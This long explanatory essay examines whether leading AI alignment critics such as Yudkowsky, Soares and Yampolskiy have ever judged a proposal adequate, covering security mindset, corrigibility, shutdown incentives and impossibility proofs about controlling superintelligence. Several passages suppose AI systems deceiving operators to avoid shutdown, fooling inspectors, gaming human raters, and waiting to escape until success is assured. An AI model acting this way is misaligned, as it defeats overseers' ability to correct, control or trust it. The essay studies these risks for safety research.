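# Whether the Sternest Critics of AI Alignment Proposals Have Ever Judged One Adequate

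## The critics, the complaint against them, and what counts as approval

AI alignment is the attempt to make an AI system reliably pursue what its designers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. An alignment proposal describes how to train or build the system, what to check along the way, and why the result should be safe. Hubinger (2020) compared eleven proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. In the first, which is representative, developers train an agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for its actions in an environment where honesty, cooperation and following human instructions lead to higher rewards. People then examine the finished model with tools meant to reveal its inner workings, and start over if they find signs of deception.

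Hubinger asks four questions about each proposal. Would we like a system that really pursued the training objective? Does the training produce such a system, or one that pursues something else and happens to score well? Could a developer with a reasonable lead carry out the training without losing that lead? And could the finished system do the jobs people want general AI for? He is lukewarm about the example above. He finds it plausible that inspection would catch a model that had learned a crude stand-in for the goal, but unlikely that it would catch one trying to fool the inspectors. He also rules out doing nothing, which is safe enough in itself but leaves everyone else's AI as dangerous as before.

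The adversarial critics are researchers who read alignment proposals looking for how they fail, and expect most to fail. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked on alignment long before large language models existed. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has his own research programme and also criticises other people's severely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further than the others and argues that nobody can control a superintelligent system.

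### Why they review like security engineers

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a philanthropist and a computer security professional. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, random use will not hit one before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the program and goes looking may well find one. Malice matters less here than search, because anything that systematically selects for strange states will reach states that accident never would. A very capable AI with a goal of its own would search in this way, which is why a long run of good behaviour in ordinary conditions does little to reassure these critics.

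The dialogue's main example is a file of passwords. A programmer with what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere. He could encrypt the key too, and hide seven keys in seven places, but a thief who can read the disk directly would probably get them all. The better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check against but cannot turn back into the original, so much less depends on keeping the file secret.

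Security mindset is the habit behind the hash: treat a design as unsafe until there is a positive argument that it holds, and rest that argument on as few assumptions as possible. MIRI's dialogue calls the argument a "safety-story" and asks for it in neutral facts. "Nobody can guess the password" will not do, since it only restates the hope. "Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, and no attacker gets more than a trillion tries" is better, because a person can stop and ask whether they believe it. (If they do, an attacker guessing at a random password has roughly one chance in a thousand.)

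Yudkowsky applies the same rule to AI. He says that someone worried that a system might improve itself overnight should build it to suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer approves, rather than try to estimate how fast it could improve. If a system would hurt its makers given enough power, and only weakness or clever containment prevents it, he wants a different system.

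The complaint against the critics follows almost directly from this method. A reviewer who needs only one flaw, and who may always imagine a smarter system than the one under discussion, can reject any proposal. If he rejects every proposal, we learn nothing about the proposals from his verdicts, and some opponents add that the position is unfalsifiable.

The dialogue gives the complaint some support, since its security expert admits that the mindset is "not entirely effable", and a proposer who fails a test that nobody can fully write down has reason to complain. But security engineers do approve of some measures, such as hashing passwords, even though they keep worrying about them afterwards.

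### The ideas behind the objections

These critics think the central difficulty is aiming a very capable system at a chosen goal and keeping it aimed there as it becomes much more capable. Soares considers this problem more technical than moral, because working out how to aim such a system at all looks harder to him than deciding where to aim it. Yudkowsky's usual example is getting an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great capability. Making strawberries rather than something else shows that somebody managed to aim the AI, and stopping afterwards suggests that it accepts limits.

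Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean a rapid gain in an AI system's general capability that its alignment does not survive. He draws an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire because these led them to leave descendants. When humans became able to reason about almost anything, they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they even invented condoms. Soares expects AI to go the same way. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, while nothing comparable pushes a system's goals toward what its designers wanted. So a developer could train a system to accept shutdown and answer moral questions well, conclude that alignment was easy, and then lose that alignment when the system's capabilities rapidly increase.

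Many people doubt this. Natural selection was not an intelligent optimiser, and developers who see the problem coming can adjust their training. Soares grants that this gives them a better chance than evolution had. He also says he is summarising his position there more than arguing for it, and the analogy rests on a single case. But someone who does not expect a sharp left turn will find many of the critics' rejections baffling, because the flaw they object to only matters if the turn happens.

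A corrigible system lets its operators correct it, change it or switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions. The system must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage. It must also preserve the programmers' control as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

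Their test case is an agent with a shutdown button. Suppose the agent scores 10 if it keeps running and 2 if someone presses the button, with even odds of a press. Its expected score is 6. If it can give up one point of its running score to deceive the operators and cut the chance of a press to one in ten, its expected score rises to 8.3, so it deceives them. If shutdown scores 20 instead of 2, the agent does better by provoking a press. Setting the two scores equal removes both incentives in this example, but Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. Researchers still disagree about what the requirements should be. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule that an agent must never cause its own shutdown, because encouraging shutdown might be the better choice for an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe.

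A pivotal act is a single large action by an aligned AI that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's example, in the list of lethal difficulties that MIRI publishes, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not advocate this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power such an act would need. The idea sets a minimum level of capability that an alignment proposal must work for. A system too weak to hurt anyone, such as his example of a sponge, is easy to make safe, but it can't stop the next developer from destroying the world six months later. He says many clever proposals fail when someone asks how they would align a system powerful enough to destroy the GPUs.

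Prosaic alignment means aligning systems built with roughly today's machine-learning methods, without a new theory of intelligence. All eleven of Hubinger's proposals are prosaic. He left out three other ways of dealing with the danger: a fundamentally different approach to AI, a decisive technology that does not use advanced AI, and a worldwide agreement not to build it. A critic could reject every prosaic proposal and still think well of one of these alternatives.

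### Grades of verdict

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares sorted the approaches he knew into groups. He thought a few were trying to attack part of the central difficulty, and a couple might add a little safety if other research solved that difficulty. He thought the largest group either assumed the difficulty away or hoped to avoid it. The grades below keep his groups and add two verdicts, "adequate" and "impossible in principle". All the examples are invented.

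| Grade | What the critic believes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | The proposal will work if people carry it out as described. | "I have attacked this training method for a year and the argument holds. Build it." |
| On target | Success on its own terms would solve part of the central difficulty, whether or not success is likely. | "I doubt your theory of how minds form goals, but a true one would get us a good part of the way." |
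| Useful aid | It helps only if something else solves the central difficulty. | "Your alarm for odd behaviour is worth installing on a system we already know how to aim." |
| Off target | It assumes the central difficulty away or tries to avoid it. | "You plan to have a loyal AI guard the others. How did you make it loyal?" |
| Impossible in principle | No proposal could ever work. | "I can prove that nobody can control a mind smarter than their own, so I need not read yours." |

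"On target" means less than "adequate", because Soares calls a solution to the sharp left turn necessary but not sufficient. He also thinks "off target" work can have value. He is glad that some people are trying to get around the central difficulty, and he counts sufficiently good global coordination as a way to win, though he thinks the world is nowhere near it. A plan that avoids the difficulty could therefore still be adequate as a way for humanity to survive. The bottom grade is also odd because it is a claim about the problem, so giving it means rejecting every proposal without reading any of them.

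A critic's decision to fund a proposal is poor evidence that the critic expects it to succeed. Soares wrote that MIRI funds, or offers to fund, nearly every researcher he sees doing novel work that would help with the central difficulty if it succeeded, though he was not optimistic that any of it would. These positions are consistent. Suppose a hundred research programmes each have a 2 per cent chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 per cent. If they all depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, it stays at 2 per cent. Soares likewise wrote that a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas, with two hundred people working on them, would start to make him hopeful even if he expected each one to fail.

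A research direction also differs from a plan for a safe system. A direction identifies something to find out, such as how a mind represents concepts, while a plan specifies what to build and why the result will be safe, as the proposal with the reward environment and the inspection tools does. Most of the approval on record is for directions. A critic who calls something "adequate" expects it to work if somebody carries it out, but a direction does not yet specify what to build, so "on target" is about the best it can get until someone turns it into a plan. Praise for a direction therefore should not count as a pass, and critics should not be called harsh for withholding one.

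### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A written standard sets out what a proposal must do to pass. For example, a reader can check a later design against the 2015 conditions for corrigibility without asking anyone at MIRI. But a critic who wrote a standard might still reject a proposal that met it.

Reviews are needed to show whether a critic applies the standard, but they vary a good deal in quality as evidence. Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* concerns iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal to train an AI to imitate a group of weaker aligned agents working together, then repeat the step. It includes Christiano's replies, so readers can see that the two men disagree about the same thing. Most of the dialogues in Soares's 2022 comparison are with imaginary versions of the researchers, and he warns that he has probably misunderstood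 some of them. A researcher who worked on Truthful AI, a proposal in the largest group in the comparison, replied that it was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment, so Soares's criticism could be correct without applying to what was proposed.

Recommendations show what a critic would spend effort on, though the earlier caution about grants applies. Verdicts on a critic's own research test whether he is only hard on rivals. Soares says that he worked on the problem himself for a few years and failed. Reactions to experiments are the hardest to interpret. Soares announces in advance that language models that answer moral questions well will not reassure him, but the announcement alone does not show whether he is holding to a prediction his theory really makes or shielding the theory from evidence.

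## What the critics have said a proposal must do to pass

In his June 2022 list of lethal difficulties, Yudkowsky set a lower bar for safety than his reputation suggests. He would accept a powerful AI, built by any method, that carries out a pivotal engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for a proof, an AI with exactly human values, or good answers to moral dilemmas, and he counts alignment as solved if anyone survives. Soares accepts the same figure in *A central AI alignment problem* and calls the pursuit of provable guarantees "silly".

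Read literally, the threshold admits a system that is certain to kill 900 million people, though Yudkowsky is not recommending one. He thinks nearly all the work lies in achieving anything better than near-certain extinction, and that a team that managed this could probably bring the risk below 5 per cent with only slightly more effort. If he is right, hardly any real project would end up with a risk of 40 per cent, so raising the limit from 5 per cent to 50 would admit almost no additional projects. The 50 per cent figure is therefore weaker evidence that his standards are lenient than it seems.

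Yudkowsky is stricter about evidence. He wants "justifiable cause to believe", in advance, that the AI will not kill everyone. If the AI runs once and nobody dies, the risk may have been 1 per cent or 60, and an outsider could not tell which from the result. The outsider has to judge the argument for safety, which people could at least make before the dangerous system exists. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* sets aside a definition much like Yudkowsky's as too minimal, so not everyone outside MIRI finds the bar high.

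### Strawberries and diamonds

Yudkowsky was using the strawberry task years before he published the threshold. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript, he explains that he chose it because the AI would have to invent its own biotechnology, but the result is clearly possible and raises no deep moral question. He says that getting two identical strawberries onto a plate without destroying the universe is 90 per cent of the alignment problem, "if not 99%".

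Even without a hostile goal, an AI that cares only about having strawberries on a plate would endanger the universe. It has a reason to build more superintelligences to help, to stop anyone from switching it off, and to put up giant fortresses around the plate, because each of these makes it a little more certain that the strawberries are there.

The wording has become stricter since 2018, when the AI had to make the strawberries without destroying the universe. In Soares's 2022 version, it must make them and then do nothing else. Taken literally, this is impossible, because the AI has to get the atoms from somewhere. Defenders of the task take it to mean that the AI should not steer the world at large, and they would let people stock a room or a football stadium with supplies first. Others object that an AI that really cared about people would fail, because passing would require it to do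 nothing while nearly two people die every second. If so, the task is harder in that respect than survival requires. The defenders answer that the most promising pivotal acts look about as hard, and hard in the same way.

An outsider could check the strawberries under a microscope. Checking that the AI did nothing else would take much longer, and an AI that can invent biotechnology may also be able to hide what it did. A developer also cannot use the task as a safe trial run, because any system that can seriously attempt it is already dangerous.

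In July 2022 Soares described the easier task of building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody would want such an AI, but the task isolates the central difficulty. Diamond is a simpler concept than a strawberry, let alone two strawberries with identical cells, because it is only carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice. The builder also doesn't need to make the AI corrigible, since it is never supposed to stop or accept correction.

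Soares thinks that we have basically no idea how to build even an AI that predictably maximises diamond. Developers could train a system to make diamond-like things in many environments, but he expects it to do something else after the sharp left turn. Diamond is also far removed from the AI's raw sensory inputs, so a developer who rewards camera images of diamond also rewards good photographs of diamond. Soares says that solving the problem well enough to build a predictable diamond maximiser "would constitute an enormous advance".

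Soares says much the same of an AI that predictably answers its operators truthfully, but he thinks it is much harder to build. Whether an answer is truthful depends on the operators' state of mind, on which ways of translating an alien concept into human terms count as manipulation, and on what a speaker may honestly leave out. Soares does not directly compare the truthful AI with the strawberry AI, but he says a truthful AI would still need to be corrigible for us to survive it. If truth is a harder concept than strawberries, the truthful AI is therefore the harder of the two to build. In his view, someone who proposes to start by making AI truthful has picked a hard case of a problem that nobody can solve for diamond.

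Not everyone near MIRI accepts these tasks as the right measure. Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, argued in a comment on Soares's post that corrigibility is not a very natural property and may not be well defined. She thinks it could be easier to have an AI learn what its user wants than to give it a narrow task with no bad side effects, because "what this agent wants" should have a fairly short mathematical description, while "no bad side effects" depends on much of what humans care about. If she is right, the strawberry task is a poor test of her kind of proposal. Yudkowsky replied that humans do not have a tidy utility function for an AI to read off, and that the people who supply the training data can be fooled. He thinks her approach is far harder.

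A working diamond maximiser would kill everyone, so nobody can pass by running one. Passing requires a theory good enough that somebody could build one from it. Outsiders would still have to decide whether they believed the theory. Even then, the theory would only be "on target", since the builder would still lack corrigibility.

### The organisation behind the proposal

Besides conditions for particular lines of research, such as interpretability and iterated amplification, Yudkowsky has described the organisation he would want to build the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can learn almost any subject). He had complained that there was no good project for a researcher to join, and an AI researcher asked him what one would look like. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* sets out his reply from November 2017, which gave six conditions with several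 levels for each.

| Condition | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The people in power do not oppose the very idea of aligning AI. | A contract gives control of the technology to researchers who understand alignment, and not to the board. | The whole command understands the danger, and the board accepts that technical leaders may erase the disks if it tries to publish the AI. |
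| Closure (keeping research secret) | Staff can get away with not publishing, at some personal cost. | A closed group inside the project keeps its work secret with the leaders' approval. | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know. |
| Security | Strangers cannot wander through the building. | Your little brother cannot steal the code. | Major governments cannot steal it unnoticed without unusual effort. |
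| Commitment to the common good | Nobody in charge openly praises dictatorship with himself as dictator. | Leaders openly favour being nice to people, and would release a cancer cure if they could. | Leaders commit themselves to something like what humanity would want on fuller reflection, and put not destroying humanity first. |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that AI does not automatically obey them. | The safety team's technical work is neither obvious nor wrong. | Someone with full security mindset, who has already invented deep safety measures, leads the technical work with almost unlimited authority. |
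| Resources | The project can attract donors and good researchers. | It can get an unusual goal done a year or more ahead of the field. | It has a two-year lead over everyone else. |

Yudkowsky added an "excellent" level for command, security and resources. Resources also have an "unrealistic" level, a single global project that can spend ten extra years on alignment. He advises against trying to create one because the attempt would only produce a more dangerous competitor. He says he tends to divide things sharply into adequate and not adequate, so "improving" is a fail. If a project with adequate secrecy merges with one that is only improving, the result is only improving.

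The secrecy follows from his guess about how events would go. He expected a project to spend at least a year with an AI that it could not yet trust with a pivotal act, but that a thief could strip of its safeguards, run at full power and destroy the world with. The lead fits what he told Harris a few months later, that the aligned version of an AI might take two years longer to build than the sloppy one. (His own summary of the six conditions mentions a lead of only a year or more.)

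An auditor could check much of this before a dangerous system exists, by reading the contract with the board or finding out whether the server room is connected to the internet. Alignment mindset is the exception. Yudkowsky wrote that getting it into a project "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", though he would not rule out a project with Christiano in technical command. He thought people with only ordinary paranoia may be unable to recognise anyone who thinks more deeply than they do, and he had no clear instructions for them that did not depend on particular people. For that reason, he called the difficulty of this condition "the real killer". This leaves two critics, Yudkowsky and Soares, as the main judges of whether a project meets the condition he thought hardest.

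Yudkowsky wrote the list in 2017 but published it only in May 2022, with reminders throughout of its age. Even when he wrote it, he did not treat the six conditions as enough. He thought that if DeepMind, then the project with the best resources, also acquired the secrecy, security, command and mindset, "it might be possible to save the Earth".

### The 2025 book and after

The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything remotely like the present understanding of AI. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* quotes this claim in order to dispute it. The claim implies a loose condition, that a proposal must involve very different methods or much better understanding to pass. But it includes no probability, and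 it doesn't specify how far a method must depart from today's, so a developer with a new training method could not tell whether it was different enough.

*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes what success would look like in the most optimistic case. Developers would not get the AI's goals exactly right at first, but they would keep improving them so that at each level of capability the AI was aligned well enough not to be catastrophically dangerous. This is less demanding than aligning a superintelligence in one attempt, and it gives people something to examine at each level. But it depends on the AI letting people change its goals, which the supplement says a smart AI would not do by default.

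Since the book came out, Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, has told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the only safe design is an AI that defers entirely to its operators, has no views about how the world ought to be, accepts modification willingly, and is indifferent to being shut down. Harms opposes giving the AI even good values, because he expects them to become distorted as it improves itself. His standard is narrower than Yudkowsky's in 2022, when Yudkowsky said he would accept any method that worked, and narrower than the 2015 conditions for corrigibility, which allowed an AI to have its own goal as long as it tolerated correction. Harms is one researcher, though, and his view does not establish that Yudkowsky or Soares has changed the standard he applies.

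### A simple proposal put to the test

Suppose a laboratory trains an AI to make whatever small object a person asks for and then stop. People rate every run, and the AI gets no reward if it does anything extra. After training, it completes 10,000 trial runs without a mistake. The laboratory then proposes to make the AI much more capable and ask it for the strawberries.

If the strawberry run is like the trials, the laboratory's 10,000 independent runs without a failure let it be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Yudkowsky says he would accept a risk more than a thousand times as large, but he would still fail the proposal because he does not believe that the strawberry run is like the trials. The AI in the trials was too weak to gain much by misbehaving. An AI that can invent biotechnology could actually prevent its own shutdown and fortify the plate,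 so it faces choices that never came up in the trials. Neither ten million clean trials nor a laxer threshold would resolve this problem.

The diamond task exposes a different weakness. The AI's rewards came from people's ratings, so it may have learned to please the raters rather than to make the objects. These two goals look the same as long as the raters can see everything that matters. If the laboratory cannot tell which goal its AI has, it cannot aim one at making diamond.

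If the laboratory also encrypts its files, leads its rivals by ten months, and has a board that wants to publish everything, it falls short on security, resources and command. New guards and a new contract might fix security and command, but they would not affect whether the AI stops.

The proposal is "off target" in the grades taken from Soares's comparison, because it assumes that the habit of stopping will survive the gain in capability. The laboratory could do better by explaining how the AI represents the object it is supposed to make, why its plans depend on that representation, and why both should hold when the AI becomes far more capable. Soares might well think the explanation was wrong and still call the work "on target".

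### Whether anyone can pass in advance

A proposer could reasonably object that these conditions are of little use because nobody can meet them until it is too late. An AI that can do the strawberry task is already dangerous, the diamond maximiser kills everyone if it works, and the critics give little weight to good results from weaker systems. In an essay about the 2025 book, the company Mechanize makes a related complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares do not "present a testable theory that can be falsified with data". *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* quotes that essay with replies.

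Yudkowsky would say that circumstances impose this requirement, because a fatal mistake with a sufficiently dangerous AI leaves nobody to try again. He thinks people would eventually solve alignment if they had unlimited retries. He also accepts that researchers could rehearse by deliberately provoking in weak systems the problems that would otherwise appear only in strong ones. This helps to the extent that they foresee the dangerous problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still hold in the stronger system, all of which he expects to be hard. According to one of the replies to Mechanize, an AI may also not attempt an escape until it knows that it could succeed, so good behaviour before then would be weak evidence of safety.

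Soares has said that his belief in the sharp left turn might be undermined before a superintelligence exists, either by a technical understanding of intelligence or by AI systems that pass certain levels of capability without such a turn. But he can't say what those levels are and only hopes to recognize them, so nobody else can check whether AI has reached them. He admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late, and says he does not find this convenient.

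These replies answer the charge that nobody could pass in advance. People approve a hashed password file without waiting for a thief to steal it, and a good enough argument about an AI could likewise pass before anyone built the AI. But the argument about passwords comes down to bits of entropy and numbers of guesses, which a stranger can check. In 2017 Yudkowsky similarly wanted an adequate project to write down its assumptions about alignment as neutral statements and keep checking whether they were true, but he did not say which statements would be enough. He doubted that a brilliant programmer with only ordinary paranoia could succeed by following any written scheme, because some of its deep ideas would turn out to be wrong or missing, and somebody would have to notice before the disaster. A proposer can therefore pass in advance, but only in the judgment of someone with the right mindset,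 and the critics recognise very few such people besides themselves.

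## Impossible in principle, or inadequate so far

Pass conditions are pointless if no method of alignment can exist, because no proposal could meet them. A critic who believes only that every proposal so far is inadequate still has to read the next one, because it might be adequate.

People often confuse the two beliefs, partly because "impossible" can describe either one. Yudkowsky once distinguished a mathematical proof of impossibility from "I can't see any way to do that", and said he had only ever used the word in the second sense. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes this remark, then lists writers who think humans can control advanced AI and writers who think they can't. He quotes the same Yudkowsky essay in both lists. In it, Yudkowsky says that building a friendly AI is "not truly impossible", and shortly afterward calls it "impossible".

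### Yampolskiy's case against control

Yampolskiy asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they put resources into it, but he could find no proof or rigorous argument that this one is. He concentrates on the hardest version, controlling a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks developers will have to face it eventually. He grants that easier versions have solutions, such as verifying a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

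One of Yampolskiy's main arguments is a dilemma about who decides. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because the exercise would do him good. Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both control and safety, because they can give contradictory or malicious orders unless they hand control over to the machine.

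This is a good argument against wanting both in full, but a weaker one against alignment. A passenger who wanted the rest stop has lost nothing he cares about, and Yampolskiy says that losing control to an AI does not necessarily mean an existential risk. Yudkowsky's threshold concerns whether people survive, so a design could meet it and still fail Yampolskiy's test.

They also disagree about how much safety is enough. Yampolskiy thinks the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", never AI that is 100 per cent safe, and that partial safety is worthless when humanity's existence is at stake. Yudkowsky would accept a risk just under 50 per cent. If the danger came only once, Yampolskiy's position would be hard to defend, since cutting the risk of extinction from 99 per cent to 40 makes survival sixty times as likely. His position is stronger if the danger recurs. An AI with a one in a thousand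 chance of losing its goal each time it modifies itself has about a 63 per cent chance of losing it within a thousand modifications. But the risk need not stay constant. If the first modification carries a 1 per cent risk and each later one half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 2 per cent. Such a system is mathematically possible, but nobody knows how to build one.

In *Don't Build Gods*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy said it took him almost a decade to reach his present view. The episode's description presents safe general superintelligence as "a mathematical impossibility".

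### What the impossibility results rule out

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than forty results and conjectures, several of which bear directly on alignment. It groups them by whether they limit what can be proved, what can be learned from finite experience, which causes the data can distinguish, which goals can be met together, or what can be computed in a reasonable time.

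| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Predicting precisely and consistently what a smarter system will do | Imperfect predictions that are good enough |
| Limits on preference deduction | Working out what people want from their behaviour alone | Working it out with added assumptions about how they plan |
| Reward corruption | Protecting a system's reward signal from error or tampering without simplifying assumptions | Protecting it under some assumptions, with enough cross-checks |
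| Uncontrollability | Perfect explicit control | Implicit, aligned and delegated control |

The last result is Yampolskiy's own theorem, which he and Brcic rate in their survey as proven only "under degenerate conditions". The proof relies on orders that refer to themselves, such as "disobey this order", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the proof applies equally to controlling a human, and even oneself. Most people control themselves well enough to hold down a job, so safety probably doesn't require perfect explicit control.

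The survey concludes that a 100 per cent guarantee of safety is impossible, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". It does not specify how high the probability must be. Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask for certainty, so its impossibility would not justify them in rejecting any proposal.

### The halting argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known impossibility argument. It rests on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, somebody could use it to write a second program that checks whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite of the answer. The second program would loop forever if the answer was "stops" and stop if it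 was "runs forever", so the answer would be wrong either way.

Alfonseca and colleagues turn a question about harm into a question about halting:

1. Suppose someone has written a checker called Harm. It takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running that program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then runs a routine that harms people. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone itself.
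3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to the harmful routine. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches it.
4. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. "Harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that T runs forever.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that no program can, so the checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this from harm to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has such a property. The theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as its length, but safety depends on what a program does.

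Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, that the state of the world may supply it with any input, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms people. On these assumptions, checking a superintelligence is as hard as checking every program, and no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general.

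The research institute IMDEA Networks, where one of the researchers works, announced in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* that the team had shown that controlling a superintelligent AI "would not be possible". Alfonseca and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself. They say that people tackle other incomputable problems by accepting approximate answers, and that doing so here would leave, at best, "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

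### One program at a time

The theorem is that every checker gets some program wrong, which does not imply that every checker gets the same program wrong. A developer who wants to build one safe AI needs only one program that somebody can check. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, makes this point with a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and ends, so anyone can predict what it will do. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

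A checker could also approve a program only if the developer supplies a valid proof of safety, and reject everything else. If its rules of proof are sound, it will never approve a harmful program. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a checker, but it must reject some harmless programs. Rejecting whatever has not been proven safe is close to security mindset. The theorem therefore gives the adversarial critics a partial defence, because any reviewer who follows fixed rules, always reaches a verdict and never passes a dangerous design will have to fail some safe ones, but it does not justify failing every safe design.

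Alfonseca and colleagues considered the reply that engineers could use restricted programs. Formal verification, which proves that software meets a specification, already works for jobs such as train scheduling. They think it is useless for superintelligence, which would have powerful sensors and take the whole state of the world as its input. CSER answers that engineers could design even a superhuman AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, and hardly anyone thinks this makes people unpredictable in principle.

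CSER seems to be right about the mathematics. Step 2 of the halting argument depends on T being harmless while isolated, so a machine's ability to simulate anything does not by itself make it impossible to check. The harder problem is that a real AI would have no routine labelled "harm people". It might give advice that persuades someone to do something disastrous, and a proof of safety would need a definition of harm that covers this. CSER also concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences that nobody predicts in practice. These are reasons to think a proof would be difficult, but the halting argument does not show that one is impossible.

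### Systems that halt and systems that rewrite themselves

More recent papers have tried to get around the argument or to show that it can't be avoided. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They conclude that developers should build alignment into the architecture instead of testing for it afterwards, and require the AI to stop after a finite number of steps.

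Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this helps only with one system at a time. He grants that an exhaustive search can decide whether any fixed, finite system is safe, though in the worst case the search would take too long to be practical. He compares it to chess, which has a finite number of positions, around 10^44, that is far too large to search. But no single algorithm can decide safety for every finite system. A general AI would also rewrite itself, so it would not stay fixed.

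His new theorem concerns a rule that rewrites each program into its successor. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status when rewritten". He argues that adding an AI supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to check a general AI would itself be a general AI that needs checking.

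Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting certificate of safety, but this does not follow from his theorem. A program that prints a number and rewrites itself every day to print the next one never stops changing, yet anyone can prove that it will only ever print numbers. He would fairly call this program narrow rather than general, but the theorem does not show that every general system lacks such a proof. The theorem also does not apply to a rewriting rule that never makes a safe program unsafe, such as one that accepts a change only with a valid proof that the change preserves safety. He treats proofs of this kind as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness, but developers might happily make that sacrifice. He also says explicitly that his result does not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

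### The textbook from the future

In his June 2022 list of lethal difficulties, Yudkowsky wrote that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that really work.

Yudkowsky compares the missing ideas to a change in how neural networks work. Each unit in a network applies a simple function to its input. Researchers used to rely mostly on the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that passes back at most a quarter of the training signal. After ten layers, leaving aside the strength of the connections, at most about a millionth of the signal remains. Its replacement, ReLU, returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. ReLU is simpler and works much better, yet the field took decades to discover and adopt it. Yudkowsky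 expects people to attempt alignment with the equivalent of sigmoids, because nobody has the textbook.

The textbook is only a thought experiment, and one happy discovery in machine learning is weak evidence that alignment also has a simple solution. But by using the thought experiment, Yudkowsky commits himself to the view that some proposal would deserve his approval. He held this view long before 2022. In an older passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he argues that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every mind anyone could design, so a single counterexample would refute it. He adds that humans are minds too, and that some are nice and wish they were nicer.

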